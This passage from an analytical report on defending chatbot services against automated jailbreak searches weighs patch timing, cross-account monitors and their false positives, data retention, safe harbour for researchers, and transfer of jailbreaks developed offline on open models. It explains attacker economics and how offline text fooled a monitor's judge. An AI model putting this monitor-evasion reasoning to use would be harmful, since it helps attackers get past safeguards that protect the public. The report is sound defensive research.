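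Davies and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument and their success against two companies' classifiers, but they don't compare searches against the same classifier before and after a patch. Results from 2023 and 2024, when newly created prompts kept working after updates, also suggest this, but those models were far easier to jailbreak. Davies and colleagues say that some defences which judge one interaction at a time could make a search slower and more complex. The companies also had a head start, because Davies and colleagues told them about the attack at least six weeks before publishing it.

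If a patch only sends the attacker back to the start, what matters is how long each search takes compared with how long its result survives. Suppose a search takes $T$ days, the provider patches the resulting jailbreak after $L$ days of use, and the attacker then begins again. The attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

$$\frac{L}{T + L}.$$

At one query a second, a search with as many queries as the institute used against Anthropic's classifiers would take 7.6 days. If the provider took 30 days to patch each jailbreak, the attacker would have a working jailbreak about 80% of the time. Patching within a day would reduce that to 12%. If patching still took 30 days but the search were ten times slower, the figure would be 28%.

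The one-day figure is a plausible target. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sets out how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards are adequate, assumes that the developer patches vulnerabilities every 24 hours. The reasoning is that someone carrying out a complicated plan can use only a few answers a day, because the rest of their time goes on other work. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could submit many prepared questions at once, which would make the patching look less useful than it is. During tests, the developer therefore also runs the patching process whenever a red-teamer has received as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day.

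Some of the formula's assumptions favour the provider. An attacker could start the next search before the current jailbreak fails, or begin from the old jailbreak and need far fewer queries. The provider also has to discover the jailbreak before the $L$ days can end. Posting a jailbreak online makes it easy to discover, but one that is kept private and used rarely may keep working for much longer than any lifetime measured here.

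Faster patching also doesn't change the cost of a search. At $330 in query fees, an attacker could replace a jailbreak every day for a year for about $120,000, which a well-funded group could afford. If each search also used up $33,000 worth of accounts, as in the earlier example, a year of daily searches would cost about $12 million. Patching and account enforcement therefore depend on each other. An attacker who faces no bans or cross-account monitor can cheaply replace whatever the provider fixes, and if the provider doesn't patch, the attacker could recoup the cost of a single expensive search over many months.

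## What do these defences cost ordinary users and safety researchers?

These defences wrongly block some requests from ordinary users. They reduce users' privacy somewhat, because a provider has to keep a record of queries to link them. Safety researchers also risk losing their accounts, because an honest test of a defence can look exactly like an attack on it.

### Honest traffic that looks like a search

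People often ask a chatbot nearly the same thing twice. In *MeanCache*, Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) recruited 20 regular ChatGPT users, including professors and graduate students, and compared each person's prompts by meaning. On average, 31% of a person's prompts closely resembled one they had sent before. The participants had sent more than 27,000 prompts in total, but 20 people are a small sample, and the count left out long prompts.

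Public chat logs also contain a lot of repetition. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested 13,197 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that about 6% were exact copies and 31% were near-copies in wording.

Much of this repetition comes from programs that fill in a template. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found 81,196 WildChat conversations that used the same template, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) mentions bots that generate images or label data. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed exact duplicates from a larger version of WildChat, then filtered out prompts that shared common seven-word phrases. The second step cut the English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830, a drop of 76%. A shop that uses one template to request 10,000 product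 descriptions sends the same kind of traffic as a Best-of-N search, which also makes small changes to a fixed request.

Software agents also repeat themselves in ordinary work. *TraceLab* (2026) describes coding agents as accumulating long contexts and calling the model frequently as they use tools. An agent that runs a test, gets an error and tries again may send most of the same text each time, so 50 attempts to fix a bug could resemble a jailbreak search.

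Research can look even more suspicious. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested how consistently two models answer questions about H5N1 bird flu. The researchers sent 15 questions and 75 rewordings of them to each model, 30 times each. That is 2,700 queries per model, 30 times the original PAIR search's limit of 90 queries per request. A monitor would detect many closely similar queries about a dangerous virus, although the safety classifier would probably have flagged few of them.

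### What a small error rate means on a large service

Suppose a provider receives $B$ harmless queries and $A$ attack queries a day. If its defence catches a share $d$ of the attack queries and has a false-positive rate of $f$, the share of its blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{Ad}{Ad + Bf}.$$

The table's figures are for 10 million harmless queries and 1,000 attack queries, assuming every attack query is caught. Sabolić and colleagues measured the two higher rates for their stateless classifier and their cross-account monitor. The lowest is the flag rate in Anthropic's trial on real traffic, assuming all of those flags were mistakes.

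| False-positive rate | Harmless queries blocked | Attack queries blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 16.7% |
| 0.35% | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.8% |
| 3.5% | 350,000 | 1,000 | 0.28% |

Attack queries make up about 0.01% of the traffic, so at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, only one block in 351 would be correct, even with a defence that catches every attack. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

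The result depends just as much on how many attacks there are. If someone sent all 660,000 queries of a long search in one day and the defence caught every one, 95% of that day's blocks would be correct at the 0.35% rate and 65% at the 3.5% rate. Most blocks can therefore be correct during a large search even if almost all of them are wrong at other times.

The 350,000 mistakes would fall mostly on people whose subject is in a blocked cluster. They would get repeated refusals, even after rewording the question, while most users would notice nothing.

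### Second reviews and slower responses

A second review can improve these figures a lot, and it only has to cover queries the first check blocked. Suppose a better model rechecks every blocked query, clears 99% of the harmless ones and mistakenly clears 5% of the attack queries. At the 3.5% rate, 3,500 harmless queries and 950 attack queries would stay blocked, and the share of blocks that are correct would rise from 0.28% to 21%. At the 0.35% rate, that share would rise from 2.8% to 73%.

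The second model may clear fewer than 99% of the harmless queries, because a harmless prompt that misleads one model may well mislead another. If it cleared only 90%, the share of blocks that were correct at the 3.5% rate would still be below 3%.

People can check the remaining flags. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that human review still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false positives. At one minute per query, reviewing 351,000 blocks would take about 730 people working eight hours a day. Reviewing only those left after the more accurate recheck would take about nine people.

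The provider can also wait for more evidence before it takes serious action. A wrongly blocked query often costs the user only a little time, whereas a wrongful ban can stop a business from working. Suppose the 10 million harmless queries come from 500,000 customers who send 20 each, and false positives hit those queries at random:

| False-positive rate | Honest accounts banned per day, ban at first flag | Honest accounts banned per day, ban at third flag in a day |
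|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | about 34,000 | about 23 |
| 3.5% | about 255,000 | about 15,700 |

Waiting for a third flag almost eliminates wrongful bans at the lower rate, but not at the higher one. Even the lower figure is too optimistic for a cross-account monitor, because its mistakes aren't random. A customer who keeps asking about a wrongly blocked subject could collect three flags within a minute. The provider would do better to count repeated blocks from one cluster as one piece of evidence and have someone check the cluster before closing any accounts.

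Providers ban some people by mistake. Anthropic, for example, overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, though it hasn't said how many of those customers had set off a safety classifier.

### How long providers keep prompts and flags

In late 2026, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for its developer service for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law required it or if it was necessary to prevent harm. These logs can contain prompts, answers and safety classifier results. Google kept prompts and answers from its Gemini developer service for 55 days to look for violations. Both periods are long enough to cover a search that takes a week or two.

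A false positive can reduce a user's privacy as well as waste their time, because a flag can extend how long a company keeps a chat. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a deleted consumer chat from its systems within 30 days. If its automated systems flag the chat as a violation, it may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Anthropic applies the same limits to flagged chats in its business products.

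Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or answers. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its strongest models and began keeping those models' traffic for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, and gives Best-of-N jailbreaking as an example. This is unusually clear public evidence that a provider stores traffic partly to find jailbreak searches.

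Many customers objected to the data retention rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that it prompted companies such as Microsoft to restrict their use of the models, and that banks, hospitals and law firms had been unable to adopt them. Within three months, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems analyse it there, and any flags go to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, some customers can use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero retention, though Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company may withdraw this option in response to misuse.

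OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks for zero-retention customers assess each interaction alone, which makes them stateless. The new system looks for patterns across interactions. The customer either stores the content or holds the encryption keys, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem. Neither company says in its announcement whether its system can compare one customer's stored prompts with another's, as a cross-account monitor would need to.

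Providers still keep some data under zero-retention contracts. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can count a customer's flags even if it has no text to compare. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. It can also withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers to investigate severe risks, and then store and read the content that its classifiers flag.

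The gap that zero retention leaves is probably hard to exploit with throwaway accounts, because both companies require approval for these contracts. An attacker with an approved customer's stolen access key could still exploit it.

### Storing less than the full text

A provider can store hashes or embeddings of prompts instead of their text. Hashes of whole prompts match only exact copies, while embeddings also match rewordings and still take little space. One of the embeddings that Sabolić and colleagues used has 512 numbers. At four bytes per number, a service with 10 million queries a day would need about 600 GB to store 30 days of such embeddings.

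An embedding can still reveal what a prompt was about. Prompts on the same subject have similar embeddings by design, so someone with the encoder could work out that a customer had asked about a particular illness, for example. The information would be more sensitive if the embedding were linked to an account.

A monitor that uses a language model as a judge also needs text for the judge to read. The main monitor of Sabolić and colleagues kept up to 256 prompts per cluster in full. Brown and colleagues stored suspicious conversations and used hashes only to remove duplicates. Sabolić and colleagues also built a second monitor, whose judge read short summaries written by another model instead of the original prompts. This second monitor's success against the unmodified search suggests that a provider could discard much of the text and still catch attackers who don't adapt, although the summaries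 would still reveal what people had asked for.

Storing less also makes mistakes harder to correct. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff can't read the prompt behind a flag, so a customer who appeals has to decide whether to show it to them. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals among the challenges for such systems.

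### The case for protecting researchers

Testing a provider's defences against jailbreak searches requires running such a search, which a working monitor should flag. The UK AI Security Institute had accounts exempt from enforcement, but an independent researcher who ran the same test on an ordinary account could expect a ban long before finishing it.

AI companies' terms add to this risk. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), says that leading companies' terms prohibit outside safety research, and that researchers who go ahead risk bans or even legal action. For example, it says the terms don't let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security.

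*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, proposes that companies make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action over good-faith research in the public interest, provided they follow established practice for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect them from account bans for the same research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protection.

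Longpre and colleagues' most important condition for legal protection is that the company must not be the only judge of whether research was done in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over this question at the time. Researchers have little protection if a company can decide afterwards that an embarrassing test was not done in good faith. Companies' existing promises of protection also generally covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, but not wider safety research.

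### Why providers are cautious

An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and a provider may not be able to tell from the queries alone. Fraudsters have already exploited Anthropic's verification of security researchers in this way. Attackers would also have a reason to steal an account that can send prohibited prompts without being banned.

Even when a researcher means no harm, a successful test produces a working jailbreak and perhaps dangerous answers, and the provider has to trust the researcher to keep both secure. With a cross-account monitor, a researcher's test could also get a cluster of queries blocked for honest users, so the provider might need to keep research traffic out of the monitor's shared state.

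These are good reasons to check who researchers are and log what they do, but weaker reasons to ban them automatically. A provider could register researchers, store their traffic and limit how much they send, but have a person review any flags on an account before closing it. It would still need an independent way to settle disputes over whether a researcher acted in good faith to meet the condition set by Longpre and colleagues.

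### What researchers can use in 2026

HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, has a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research. It protects research whose results are used mainly to make an AI system or its users safer. Demanding payment before revealing a finding or copying a system to build a competitor may not qualify. The statement covers only the systems of the company that adopts it. If a bank adopted it for a chatbot built on Claude, the bank's promise not to act against researchers would not bind Anthropic, which could still block their traffic.

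The largest AI companies mostly choose their own testers. The security news site CyberScoop reported in 2026 that OpenAI vets applicants for a network of outside red-teamers, commissions their work and decides who gets each task. Some members work only five to ten hours a year. That is enough time to try some ready-made jailbreaks, but Davies and colleagues needed months to develop their search. Researchers can also apply to a separate OpenAI programme for research on safety and misuse. Anthropic has a disclosure policy for good-faith security research as well as its bounty for universal jailbreaks.

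A few researchers get much deeper access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an independent safety organisation, the same access as an employee. It also lists companies, including DeepSeek and Meta, that publish the weights of their strongest models. Researchers can attack those models on their own computers without risking a ban, but they can't use them to test the classifiers, monitors and enforcement that protect closed services such as Claude or ChatGPT.

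## Is stealth the main advantage of searching offline on an open model?

Stealth is probably the main advantage of searching offline when a provider monitors queries and bans accounts, but only if the jailbreak still works on the provider's model. Jailbreaks developed on other models usually fail against the best-guarded models. They often work against weakly guarded ones, but searching directly on those models would take so few queries that the attacker would have little to hide.

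The argument for stealth is that a monitor can't detect a search the provider never receives, a limit Chen and colleagues conceded in 2019. Better monitoring makes a search on the target harder but doesn't affect an offline search, so an attacker gains more by moving offline as monitoring improves. The monitor that Sabolić and colleagues tested completely stopped the UK AI Security Institute's unmodified search, so an attacker who couldn't adapt that search would do better with any offline method that works at all.

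But the argument doesn't establish how often an offline method works. That depends on transfer, the success on one model of an attack developed on another.

### Transfer between image classifiers

In a transfer attack on an image classifier, the attacker alters a picture until their own classifier misclassifies it, then submits the altered picture to the target.

Chen and colleagues measured how often this works and how well a provider can defend against it. They gave the attacker an advantage by training the attacker's classifier on the same pictures as the target. They then retrained the target on adversarial examples made with several classifiers other than the attacker's, a defence called ensemble adversarial training.

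| | Original target | Retrained target |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures misclassified | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| Fast attack, any wrong label | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| More thorough attack, any wrong label | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| More thorough attack, one chosen wrong label | 18.8% | 1.0% |

Retraining cut the fast attack's success from 73.8% to 14.4%. The retrained classifier got unaltered pictures wrong at about the same rate, so the attack may have caused very few extra errors. But retraining also nearly doubled the mistakes on unaltered pictures, an increase many services would find unacceptable.

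Retraining helped much less against an attacker who queried the target. The Boundary Attack still succeeded 95% of the time, though the detector flagged it 391 times on average. The two defences therefore cover weaknesses in each other.

An attacker can also do part of the work offline. Chen and colleagues tested an attack that used 8,192 queries to build a local imitation of the target, then ran the rest of the attack on the imitation. It triggered 82 detections, compared with 288 for the ordinary Boundary Attack. But it succeeded only 14% of the time, and 5% against the retrained target.

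### Transfer between language models

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of online and offline attacks on safety classifiers. The target, built for the study, was an open model with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Ready-made persuasive rewordings of harmful requests never got past it. An attack that could query the target and learn which part had blocked each attempt succeeded on 71% of requests. A version developed offline, on a simpler stand-in for the classifiers, succeeded on 33%.

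The 33% figure shows that an attacker can do much of the search without querying the target. It slightly overstates what a real attacker could achieve, because the researchers chose the best offline results by checking them on the target's separate parts, which a real attacker usually couldn't do. On the other hand, the researchers set the classifiers strictly enough to refuse 15% of harmless queries, far more than a commercial provider could accept.

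Sabolić and colleagues found that text developed offline could also mislead a cross-account monitor, making its judge accept the attacker's clusters for all 35 harmful requests. The text didn't get past the separate query classifier, so the attacker still had to run a search on the target. The offline work made the monitor misjudge the search queries, though the provider could still see them. The researchers also found some text that got past both classifiers, which would have removed the need for the online search. Their stand-in for the judge had different instructions but the same purpose, so an attacker who knew less about the defence might do worse.

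Several papers from 2026 tested transfer to commercial models. *ContextualJailbreak* took 40 jailbreaks that had drawn the most harmful possible answers from gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model, and sent them unchanged to closed models. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues) started from a much smaller open model, and *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* used an even smaller one.

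| Source | Developed on | Anthropic models | OpenAI models | Google models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ContextualJailbreak* | gpt-oss-120B | Opus 4.7: 17.5%; Sonnet 4.6: 15.0% | GPT-5: 70.0%; GPT-4o mini: 90.0% | Gemini 3 Flash: 70.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Sonnet 4.5: 20.8% | GPT-4.1: 29.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 36.2% |
| *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B | – | o4-mini: 64.0% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 71.3% |

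The papers used different requests and different judges of success, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Even for one model, results vary a lot between methods. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), the best method succeeded on 18.67% of requests to GPT-5, and most of the others never succeeded.

The definition of success accounts for some of this. *ContextualJailbreak* counted an answer as a success if a competent person could use it with a little more research. If only the most harmful answers count, its success rate falls to 17.5% on GPT-5 and 7.5% on Opus 4.7.

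These comparisons also don't show how often the closed models would have answered without the offline search, so it is hard to tell how much the search contributed. That rate can be high. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested images developed on an open model. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 26% of requests with the attack and 24% without it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 20% with the attack and 30% without it.

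Wu and colleagues do report how well their initial prompts worked on several open targets. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the initial prompts succeeded on 21.4% of requests, and the versions improved by offline search on another model succeeded on 41.2%. Across six open models, the improvement was between 20 and 28 percentage points. Offline search therefore helped, but much of the success came from prompts that were already fairly effective.

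The choice of open model matters too. In *ContextualJailbreak*, jailbreaks developed on gpt-oss-120B worked on 46% to 72% of requests to three smaller open models, while those developed on the smaller models worked on only 2% to 24% of requests to gpt-oss-120B. As open models get stronger, attackers may therefore be able to develop jailbreaks that transfer better.

None of these tests covers the newest closed models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The closest evidence is FAR.AI's July 2026 test, in which no fixed jailbreak was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. As of February 2026, Davies and colleagues knew of no transfer attack that had found a universal jailbreak against the biological-misuse classifiers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. Transfer is clearly possible, but nobody has publicly shown that it can replace a long search against the strongest classifiers.

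### How many trials the target still receives

An attacker can't be sure that an offline jailbreak works on the target until they try it there. Suppose each candidate works with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the first success comes on trial $k$ is $(1-p)^{k-1}p$, so the expected number of trials is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,(1-p)^{k-1}p = \frac{1}{p}.$$

If $p = 0.05$, the attacker needs 20 trials on average. There is a 36% chance that the first 20 all fail, and reaching a 95% chance of success takes 59 trials.

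If 5% of the candidates found offline work on the target, an attacker needs to send it about 20 queries for each success. PAIR needed about 24 for each success against GPT-4, so moving that search offline would hide very few queries. The institute's search against Anthropic's classifiers needed about 660,000, or 33,000 times the offline figure, but no published result supports assuming a 5% success rate against those classifiers.

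The formula is too optimistic if failures occur together. Candidates developed on the same open model often share a weakness, so a target that resists one may resist them all. Suppose an attacker has 100 harmful requests and gives up on each after 20 trials. The candidates' average success rate could be 5% because every candidate has a 5% chance on every request, or because candidates work half the time on 10 of the requests and never on the other 90.

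| | Requests answered | Queries sent | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 5% chance | about 64 | about 1,283 | 20 |
| All successes on 10 requests | 10 | about 1,820 | 182 |

In the second case the attacker sends nine times as many queries per success, nearly all of them on requests that will never work. They can't tell whether a request will never work or has just been unlucky so far, so they keep sending prompts that the provider may flag.

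Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr's results in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) show this kind of clustering. They studied prompt injection, in which text hidden in an email or web page makes an AI agent follow an attacker's instructions, and tried four injections on each task, six times each. One type of attack succeeded in 4.7% of trials against GPT-5. If the trials had been independent, it would have succeeded at least once on about 69% of tasks, but it did so on only 30%. Another type succeeded in 4.5% of trials but on only about 14% of tasks, not the expected 67%. These attacks were developed on GPT-5, so candidates developed on another model might cluster even more.

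### When stealth is worth less

Even when an attacker searches offline, the target's operator can see the attempts made on the target. The offline attack in *STACK* used up to 40 attempts per request. McKenzie and colleagues thought that API monitoring would be less likely to catch it than their online attack. That is plausible, but a cross-account monitor might well group the attempts if they all carry the same jailbreak text.

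An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak offline still has to send it to the provider with each question, which gives the provider another chance to notice the repeated text, patch the jailbreak and ban the account. This limits how long the attacker can use the jailbreak but doesn't undo the first few answers, so stealth is most useful to someone who needs only one or two.

If accounts are cheap and the provider can't link them, the attacker has less reason to avoid flags. In the earlier example of a search that used up 33,000 accounts, bans would add only $330 to the cost at one cent per account, compared with $33,000 at $1. But a cross-account monitor can recognise the prompts whichever account sends them, so the attacker has a reason to search offline even if accounts are free.

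Attacks on weakly guarded models need so little searching that stealth hardly matters. *ContextualJailbreak* attacked open models directly and, within ten attempts, got harmful answers to 100% of requests on Qwen3-8B and 96% on Llama 3.1 70B. On gpt-oss-120B, it got harmful answers to 40% of requests within ten attempts and 90% within 100.

Even strong closed models sometimes give harmful answers within the first two rounds of a conversation. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports five test conversations with each of three models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers in the first round of two conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the first round of one, and GPT-5.2 in the second round of one. The sample is far too small to rank the models, but it shows that some requests need hardly any search.

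Stealth should therefore be most valuable against a model that takes a long search to break directly but is still vulnerable to jailbreaks found on other models. Such models may be rare, because the safeguards that make a search longer often make transfer harder too.

### Do gradients or cheaper attempts matter more?

Attackers may instead want an open model for its gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to the input would affect the output, so it can guide a search much more directly than a yes-or-no answer.

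Recent evidence for this view is weak. Hofer and colleagues compared a gradient-guided attack on an open model with a version that proposed changes at random. The random version did at least as well, succeeding about 33% of the time versus 25%. A search that used only the model's replies did much better than the gradient-guided attack across their full set of tasks (about 45% versus 24%) and took less than half as long per run on a single task.

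Text produced with gradients also transferred badly. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, injections that had worked on a small Qwen model succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the paper on attention-guided rewards, jailbreak strings made with Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded on 2.0% of requests to o4-mini, compared with 18.7% for prompts made with PAIR, which uses no gradients.

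Gradients can still be useful. Wu and colleagues used them and then converted the results into ordinary text, which succeeded on about a fifth of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The version of their attack that worked best on the model used to develop it transferred worse to every other model. An attacker who uses gradients to fit one model closely may be fitting features that the target doesn't share.

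A better rival explanation is that each attempt is cheaper and easier offline. An attacker can query their own model without fees, rate limits or blocked replies, and can read its exact scores instead of a yes or no. The offline attack in *STACK* took 15 GPU-hours to develop, compared with 507 for the online one. Both ran on the researchers' own hardware, and the offline version made far fewer attempts, so this doesn't show that each offline attempt takes 34 times less compute.

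A long offline search saves much more by avoiding bans than by avoiding fees, unless accounts are very cheap. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, a 15-hour offline search would cost $45, which is $285 less than the institute's $330 in fees. With the $1 accounts from the earlier example, avoiding bans would save about another $33,000. At one cent per account, fees and bans would matter about equally. This supports the stealth argument where accounts are expensive, provided that an offline search this cheap could produce a jailbreak that works on the target.

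That condition matters because an offline attacker has less information about the target. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) measured the effect for models that check code for security flaws. One kind of edit fooled a detector 92.60% of the time when it was developed on that detector, but only 26.94% of the time when it was developed on another model. Other kinds of edit transferred much better, so the loss isn't always this large. In *STACK*, the attack's success rate fell from 71% to 33% when the researchers moved it offline.

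### Defences that work without seeing the search

A provider that can't observe the search has to make the resulting prompt less likely to work. Checking the model's answer is one of the most useful ways to do this, because a harmful answer is harmful however the attacker developed the prompt. In many of the GPT-5 tests in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, the model began a harmful answer but a separate detection layer stopped it.

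McKenzie and colleagues say their offline attack would not have worked against a classifier that checks an answer while the model is writing it, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Such a classifier would have read harmful content before reaching the text meant to mislead it.

They also recommend that providers keep their safety classifiers private and make them different from any model an attacker can download. A provider could train its classifiers on private data and avoid releasing closely related models or offering them as a separate moderation service. The better transfer within the Qwen family supports this advice. But privacy alone may not be enough, since jailbreaks developed on OpenAI's open model worked just as well on Gemini 3 Flash as on GPT-5.

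Providers can also run offline searches and train their models and classifiers on the results, as Chen and colleagues did for images. They would have to check that this training didn't cause many more refusals of harmless requests. The low transfer rates to Claude suggest that strong resistance is possible. *ContextualJailbreak* attributes these rates to Anthropic's safety training, but the test didn't separate the model's own refusals from the effect of other safeguards.

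The remaining trials are the provider's last chance to respond. McKenzie and colleagues suggest making refusals look the same whether they come from the model or a classifier, so that an attacker can't tell which part of a jailbreak failed. Account bans also help. If an attacker needs 20 trials and the provider closes an account after three serious flags, the attacker could need seven accounts. That is a modest number, but it rises quickly if candidates tend to fail together. At 182 queries per success, as in the clustered example, the attacker could need about 60 accounts.
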